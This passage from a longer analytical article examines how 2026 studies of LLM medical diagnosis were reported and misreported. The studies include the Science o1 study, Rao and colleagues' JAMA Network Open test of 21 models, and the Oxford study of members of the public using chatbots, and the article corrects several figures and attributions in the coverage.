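The credit matters more because another study of LLMs was in the news. On 30 April, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reported six experiments comparing LLMs from OpenAI's o1 series with doctors. This is the *Science* study that epocrates summarised.

Harvard has a stronger claim to this study. Thomas Buckley, one of the two joint first authors, and Arjun Manrai, one of the senior authors, work in Harvard Medical School's Department of Biomedical Informatics. Peter Brodeur, the other first author, and Adam Rodman, another senior author, are at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital outside the Mass General Brigham group. The third senior author, Jonathan Chen, is at Stanford. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026), published in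 Fortune on 4 May, credited both Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* fairly calls the study "Harvard-led".

The two research teams share no authors, but their institutions overlap. Brodeur's co-authors include doctors at Massachusetts General and at Brigham and Women's, so even a careful reader of the affiliations could think one group wrote both papers.

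Five of the six experiments used written cases and o1-preview, an early release of o1. The 78.3% success rate that epocrates reported comes from one of these experiments, which used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the correct diagnosis first 52% of the time. On five cases about managing a patient, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual reference sources.

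The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients from Beth Israel's emergency department. Two senior doctors and two models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each visit. Two other doctors then rated the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and could rarely guess. The table gives the share of lists that contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

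| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded on 51 patients and the two doctors on 42 and 38. All three improved with more information, but the doctors gained about 24 and 20 percentage points and o1 only about 14. On this task, having little information hurt the doctors' performance more than o1's. That fits poorly with the common explanation of the JAMA Network Open result, that LLMs are unusually bad at the uncertain start of a case.

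### Same model, opposite headlines

Both o1 and GPT-4o were also among the 21 models that Rao and colleagues tested. So o1, which beat two doctors at triage in one study, failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions in the other.

The two studies probably conflict mostly because they marked answers differently. The *Science* team required only that the true diagnosis be on the list. For the woman who gets out of breath on the stairs, an answer of only "heart failure" would have passed in the *Science* study but failed in the hospital group's. The studies also used different cases, and only the *Science* study had doctors do the same task.

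Brodeur and colleagues did measure something closer to Rao and colleagues' concern. For 18 teaching cases, they checked what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on the first list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, but a quarter of its answers scored 62% or lower, and the model did not do significantly better than doctors. A chatbot can therefore be very good at including the right disease and still leave out a dangerous alternative. This is the best evidence in the *Science* paper for the hospital group's caution, and it received far less attention than the emergency cases.

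The abstract of the *Science* paper slightly overstates the model's advantage. It says the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, but on six older diagnostic cases the difference was not statistically significant (97% for the model against 74% for doctors with their usual references). Peter Attia MD describes the results better, saying the model "matched or exceeded" the doctors.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but called the opening of its press release too optimistic. According to the release, the AI outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Carneiro pointed out that it had only given second opinions on possible diagnoses and had made no decisions in real time. The two doctors it beat specialized in internal medicine,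 not emergency medicine. Harvard Magazine nevertheless wrote that the model had proved it could conduct "real world triage".

Harvard Magazine also wrongly attributed the emergency result to o1-preview, as did Peter Attia MD. Brodeur and colleagues used the full o1 for those cases. The difference is small, and both versions are old. *Science* published the paper 16 months after Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) released an earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The final title omits the word "superhuman".

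### Could readers mix up the two?

Fortune reported on 4 May that a Harvard study had found AI better than doctors at diagnosis, and Pulse Uganda reported on 7 May that Harvard Medical School had found it wrong 80% of the time. Someone who read both would naturally have concluded that Harvard had contradicted itself within a week or that one of the reports was false. Anyone who searched for Harvard and AI diagnosis to find the study Pulse Uganda described could well have found the *Science* paper instead.

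The two studies are easier to confuse because "Harvard", "AI" and "80%" could describe either result. M3 Global Research, which covered both, rounds the *Science* model's success rate for including the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities to about 80%. The best-known figure from the hospital group's study is a failure rate of more than 80%, also for lists of possible diagnoses.

Despite this, no outlet is known to have confused them. M3 Global Research used the Harvard name only for the *Science* study and identified the other by its journal and date. Peter Attia MD also distinguished them, giving full references for both. Pulse Uganda's figures all come from the hospital group's study, so it could have taken only the Harvard name from the *Science* coverage. The timing makes that possible, but the affiliations listed in the hospital group's paper are a simpler explanation.

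Readers would be less likely to notice if they confused the study with a third one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI models fall short in clinical conversations* reported earlier work, also labelled a "Harvard study", in which LLMs that did well on medical exams struggled to diagnose accurately in more realistic conversations. This is so close to Pulse Uganda's message that a reader who found the earlier study by mistake would have little reason to keep looking.

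## From test result to public warning, April to December 2026

Rao and colleagues aimed their warning mainly at companies, cautioning against "vendor claims" that general-purpose LLMs are ready for clinical use with patients. They write that the most responsible role for the models today is low-uncertainty work under a clinician's supervision. Over the following weeks, journalists turned this into advice for people at home with a rash or a cough. An automated database of AI incidents recorded the study as a case of harm.

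Most of the advice was sensible, but the 80% figure only weakly supports it. A study published two months earlier did test members of the public, and its results suggested a different problem.

### Futurism joins the study to a survey

Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism came out in the same week as the study. According to its headline, millions of Americans are talking to AI instead of going to the doctor, and the AI is giving them "horrendously flawed" medical advice. The first claim comes from a survey by the West Health-Gallup Center and the second from the JAMA Network Open study, but neither examined the advice that chatbots had given these Americans.

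The article's only figure on the quality of advice in real conversations is a self-reported survey result near the end. One in ten respondents said that AI had given them potentially unsafe advice, which would have made a much calmer headline. The true share could be higher, because people can't report bad advice they didn't recognise.

Tangermann also presented the two stages of each case as two kinds of case. He wrote that the models failed more than 80% of the time on ambiguous symptoms and 40% of the time on "more straightforward cases" with examination findings and test results. Both figures came from the same 29 cases at different stages, and the second should be "under 40%". A reader with a simple complaint could wrongly conclude that a chatbot would misdiagnose it 40% of the time.

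Outlets also reported the survey's figures differently. Tangermann reports that a quarter of American adults, or 66 million people, have asked AI about their health, and that 14% of them, or over nine million, skipped a visit to a provider as a result. The Philadelphia Inquirer, carrying the Washington Post's story, also says 14% of AI users but gives the number as "about 14 million people". Tangermann's number is probably right, since 14% of 66 million is 9.2 million. The larger number doesn't match 14% of all adults either, which would be about 37 million. Someone may have copied the 14 from the percentage into the count.

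Other answers complicate the warning. Of the people who had consulted AI, 27% gave not wanting to pay for a doctor's visit as a reason, and 14% said they couldn't pay for one. Almost half said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider, and 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. These are people's own impressions and may be too positive. Advice to see a doctor instead is of little use to someone who can't afford one. That person needs to know whether a chatbot is better than a search engine or nothing at all, which the JAMA Network Open study doesn't show.

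### Hoodline and NBC Boston

On 22 May the local news site Hoodline published *Boston Docs Put AI Chatbots To The Test* (2026), which it labels as AI-assisted. The article handles the main result better than many of the April reports. It reports that failure rates for a "complete" differential diagnosis topped 80% in many cases, and that the models often reached the right final diagnosis once they had all the details. The word "complete" gives readers a fair idea of why so many answers failed.

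The article is less reliable in its attributions, crediting the paper with the statement that chatbots "are not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment". Succi said this in Mass General Brigham's press release, and Tangermann had correctly attributed it to him. The mistake matters little because the paper reaches a similar conclusion. But "clinical-grade deployment" suggests use by a hospital or company, and Hoodline used the phrase to end a list of tips for patients.

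Hoodline also quotes Succi telling the television station NBC Boston that no chatbot, whether publicly available or medically specific, is "remotely as good as a physician". The study didn't test this claim, since it included no physicians and no medically specific chatbots. It is a reasonable opinion for a doctor to hold, because physicians examine patients, notice what patients leave out and take responsibility for the outcome. Three weeks earlier, however, Brodeur and colleagues had reported that o1 did better than two doctors at listing possible diagnoses when patients arrived in an emergency department. Hoodline doesn't mention that result, and a reader could easily think the Boston team had measured Succi's comparison.

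Hoodline sensibly advises readers to save the conversation, note anything that might be missing from it, show it to their provider and make no urgent decision based on a chatbot's answer alone. This advice would be just as sound if the failure rate had been 30%. Hoodline introduces it by saying that "the study's implications are clear", but nobody in the study saved a conversation or showed one to a doctor.

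Hoodline links the study to a warning from ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that named the misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* dates ECRI's report to 21 January, almost three months before the study came out, so the warning was not based on the study's 80% figure. ECRI's reasons included confident but wrong diagnoses, invented body parts, dangerous product recommendations and unnecessary tests. Patients have more reason to worry about these than about an incomplete list of possible diagnoses.

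### One study, two entries in a harm database

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of news reports about AI causing harm or threatening to. Software writes the entries, and each page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official views. The monitor has two entries on the Mass General Brigham study. *AI Language Models Fail at Early Clinical Reasoning, Raising Patient Safety Concerns* classes it as a hazard, meaning that harm could plausibly follow, while *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* classes it as an incident, meaning that harm has happened.

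| | Hazard entry | Incident entry |
|---|---|---|
| What the models got wrong | "Adequate early differential diagnoses" | "Medical diagnoses" |
| How often | Over 80% of cases | Over 80% of cases, with incomplete information |
| With full information | Accurate | Error rates "remained high" |
| Reason for the label | No actual harm reported, but unsupervised use could lead to it | "Realized harm" from use in diagnosis |

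The hazard label is the right one. The patients in the study were written cases, so no one received the wrong treatment because of a model's answer. The explanation for the incident label is that diagnostic errors "can cause harm," but this treats possible harm as harm that has already happened.

The two entries probably differ because of the news reports behind them. The hazard entry uses "differential diagnosis", as the hospital's release did, while the incident entry has "misdiagnose" in its title, as the Financial Times headline apparently did. If chatbots had misdiagnosed people, calling it an incident would be reasonable. Two entries aren't enough to prove that the verb caused the error, and the same software might have classified the same article differently on another day. Even so, this is the clearest sign that the choice of verb had effects beyond the headline.

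Anyone counting the monitor's entries would count this study twice, once as an injury. Checking the harm type wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both entries list physical injury and name consumers as the people affected.

### The 82% figure

The website StartupFortune attributed a figure of 82% to a "Digital Health Safety Council", but no organisation of that name, or study by one, has been found.

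The only evidence that this is the JAMA Network Open result with a wrong number and an invented source is that 82 is slightly more than 80. The figure could have come from a different test or been made up. Until someone produces the study, there is no good reason to repeat the number or to count it as another distortion of Rao and colleagues' work.

### Does the warning need the number?

Rao and colleagues conclude that current LLMs can't be relied on for unsupervised clinical decisions with patients. They can conclude this without knowing how many people a chatbot would harm. A learner who fails the written driving test doesn't get a licence, even though the test doesn't estimate how many crashes that person would cause. Similarly, a company that wants to sell a chatbot as a diagnostician should have to show that it is safe, and poor results on a basic task are a reason not to allow the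 sale.

Competent drivers usually pass the written driving test, but no doctors took the test in this study. If good doctors also failed 70% of the differential questions under the same marking, a failure rate above 80% would reflect the questions more than the models. So the test supports caution, but it can't show that a patient would be better off with a doctor's list of possible diagnoses.

Few of the people involved dispute the warning. In the Post's story, Succi and Tiller recommend using AI to supplement medical professionals, not replace them. Anthropic told the Post that its usage policy classes diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses, for which a qualified professional must review any AI-assisted content or decision. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, wants independent testing through government regulators or a trade group that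 could award a seal of approval.

It is good advice not to rely on a chatbot alone, but a writer who justifies it by saying that chatbots are wrong 80% of the time gives a false reason. A reader who then asks a chatbot ten simple questions and gets ten good answers may stop believing the warning altogether.

### When members of the public used the chatbots

Better evidence was available in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ordinary people got on with chatbots. The Oxford team worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to respond as though the situation had arisen at home.

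The researchers randomly assigned some participants to one of three LLMs: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest, a control group, could use any source they liked, and most used a search engine. Everyone had to say what the problem might be and what to do about it, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using a chatbot |
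|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

When people used the chatbots, the success rate for naming a condition fell by about 60 percentage points. Participants who used a chatbot did no better at either task than the control group. Science News reported that people who used search tools identified the condition more than 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for those who used a chatbot, a statistically significant difference.

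Most of the loss happened in the conversations between participants and models. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the team read 30 of the exchanges and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, while the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the study, told Science News that people tend to give details slowly rather than all at once. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

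Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. The first told GPT-4o they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and it advised seeking immediate medical attention. The second described a "terrible headache", and it suggested a migraine and advised rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported this advice as taking aspirin and staying home.

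The failure in the Oxford study differs from the one in the Boston study, where the models already had the facts of the case. In the Oxford study, the models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the facts, but people often didn't supply them or didn't use the answer. Both studies tested GPT-4o, but only the Boston one required a complete list.

The Oxford result also limits what any written test can show about consumer use. Bean and colleagues found that neither multiple-choice medical benchmarks nor simulations in which software plays the patient could predict the failures with real users. They didn't check the PrIME-LLM score, which came later, but it is based on the same kind of written question. A model could get a perfect score on the MSD Manual's cases and still tell someone who had described a dangerous headache badly that they didn't need urgent care.

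The study also has limits. It used only ten scenarios, and its participants weren't ill. A person with a real headache might describe it more or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. OpenAI told the Post that more than 250 practising physicians were helping it make its latest model more likely to ask follow-up questions, which is the right thing to work on if Mahdi is correct.

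The researchers' own publicity also slightly overstates the results. On their project page, they write that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The comparison with search supports this by a modest margin for naming the condition. For choosing what to do, they report only that chatbot users did no better than the control group, not that they did worse. People with a search engine still failed to name the condition more than half the time, so warning them to switch from a chatbot back to Google wouldn't help them much.

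Even so, this study is much stronger support for a public warning than the 80% figure. It concerns people using chatbots, it has a control group, and it suggests practical advice, which is to tell the chatbot everything at the start and not to dismiss an alarming symptom because the chatbot's answer is calm.

### ChatGPT Health

In May, the blog Awesome Capital (2026) used the Boston result to warn readers about OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which was not among the 21 models tested. It described the failure rate as an error rate that "exceeded 80% across all models". The blog argued that ChatGPT Health has the same underlying mechanism as the tested models because it also generates text from statistical patterns. That may be so, but the same argument would apply to every LLM, and some are plainly better at medicine than others.

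Researchers had already tested the product itself. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for 960 responses. The product underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill. It also did badly on non-urgent cases and did best on cases of intermediate urgency.

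This is more relevant to a patient than an incomplete list, because a person told to wait may delay getting care. But the study used written cases, so it did not count people harmed, and its fixed format may not match how patients talk to the product. OPB reported the 52% as a result for "the bots", although the study tested only one. Like the 80%, this figure was starting to be applied to products that had not been tested.

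### Microsoft's 83%

By the autumn, the most prominent new result favoured AI. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* on 22 October, in which a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials.

MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents, starts with limited information and asks questions before it commits to an answer. Succi had said LLMs were not very good at this. The result is hard to reconcile with his belief that their weakness at the start of a case is built into the technology. It fits better with the idea that a model used alone settles on an answer too early and that a better procedure for using it can prevent this.

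The new study doesn't refute the old one, though, because they measured different tasks. Microsoft's 83% is the share of diagnoses that were correct, while the 80% is the share of lists that were imperfect. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show how much AI improved between April and October.

The study also doesn't settle whether people should consult chatbots at home. A simulated case gives an accurate answer to any question the system asks, while a real patient may forget to mention blood thinners, play down chest pain or stop typing halfway through. The Oxford models identified 94.9% of the conditions when they had the facts, but that didn't help the people who used them. Until someone tests MAI-DxO with members of the public, there is no way to know how close it would come to the same 83%.

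The test cases were also difficult, while most people who ask a chatbot about a cough have nothing rare. A system that does well on such cases could still alarm them or recommend tests they don't need. The doctors were generalists working without a team of specialists, so 36% is not what a patient with a mysterious illness should expect from a good hospital. Fox News, to its credit, mentions both the simulation and the lack of specialists near the top of its report.

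*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the research, is more accurate than either headline. It describes the overall picture as "neither one of clinical equivalence nor of simple failure". One study it cites, by Hager and colleagues, used 2,400 real patient cases in a simulated clinic and found that LLMs were sensitive to the amount and order of the information they received. The review also notes that newer models have become better at generating differential diagnoses.

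### Corrections and later use

No correction to the JAMA Network Open paper has come to light, though the paper contains some small errors. It names two different models as the lowest scorer, and one sentence gives GPT-4.5's advantage on picture questions as both 0.10 (10 percentage points) and "nearly a 5-point increase". Neither error affects the main result.

The Oxford paper received a *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) on 17 April, four days after the Boston study appeared. Someone searching for a correction to "the chatbot diagnosis study" could find that notice and think it applies to the Boston study.

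No outlet is known to have corrected its report, although some contained clear errors. Business Standard could have removed Meta from its list of developers, and The Week could have removed the 50% from its headline. Republished copies make errors harder to correct. A public-health network's news page also ran Iraola Iribarren's Euronews story, including the misleading phrase "primary patient diagnosis", and a correction by Euronews wouldn't automatically reach that copy.

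The 80% figure seems to have faded from the news by the autumn, replaced by other numbers. No report found from September or later repeats it as a current finding, though the April articles are still online. On 19 October, Yesil (2026), in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*, warned that consumer chatbots answer basic health questions inaccurately nearly 24% of the time. That figure probably comes from a Pennsylvania State University study. ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* (2026) describes the study and reports that about 76% of answers were accurate, so here too the stronger warning used the error rate.

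The general tone had also become more favourable. In August, The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) said that doctors were still better at weighing treatment options. The same site had earlier reported in a headline that half of AI health answers are wrong. Both articles could be right about the evidence they cover, but a regular reader would have struggled to decide whether to trust a chatbot.

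Some of the most useful coverage skipped that question and explained how to use a chatbot. In May, in Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026), Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author of the *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues, said that AI can be helpful and gave tips on when and how to use it safely. About 32% of adults had already turned to a chatbot for medical advice, according to the article. Rodman discussed the subject again on Boston public radio on 9 November, with Bedford and Lopez (2026), in *Harvard physician shares how to talk to AI about your health*.
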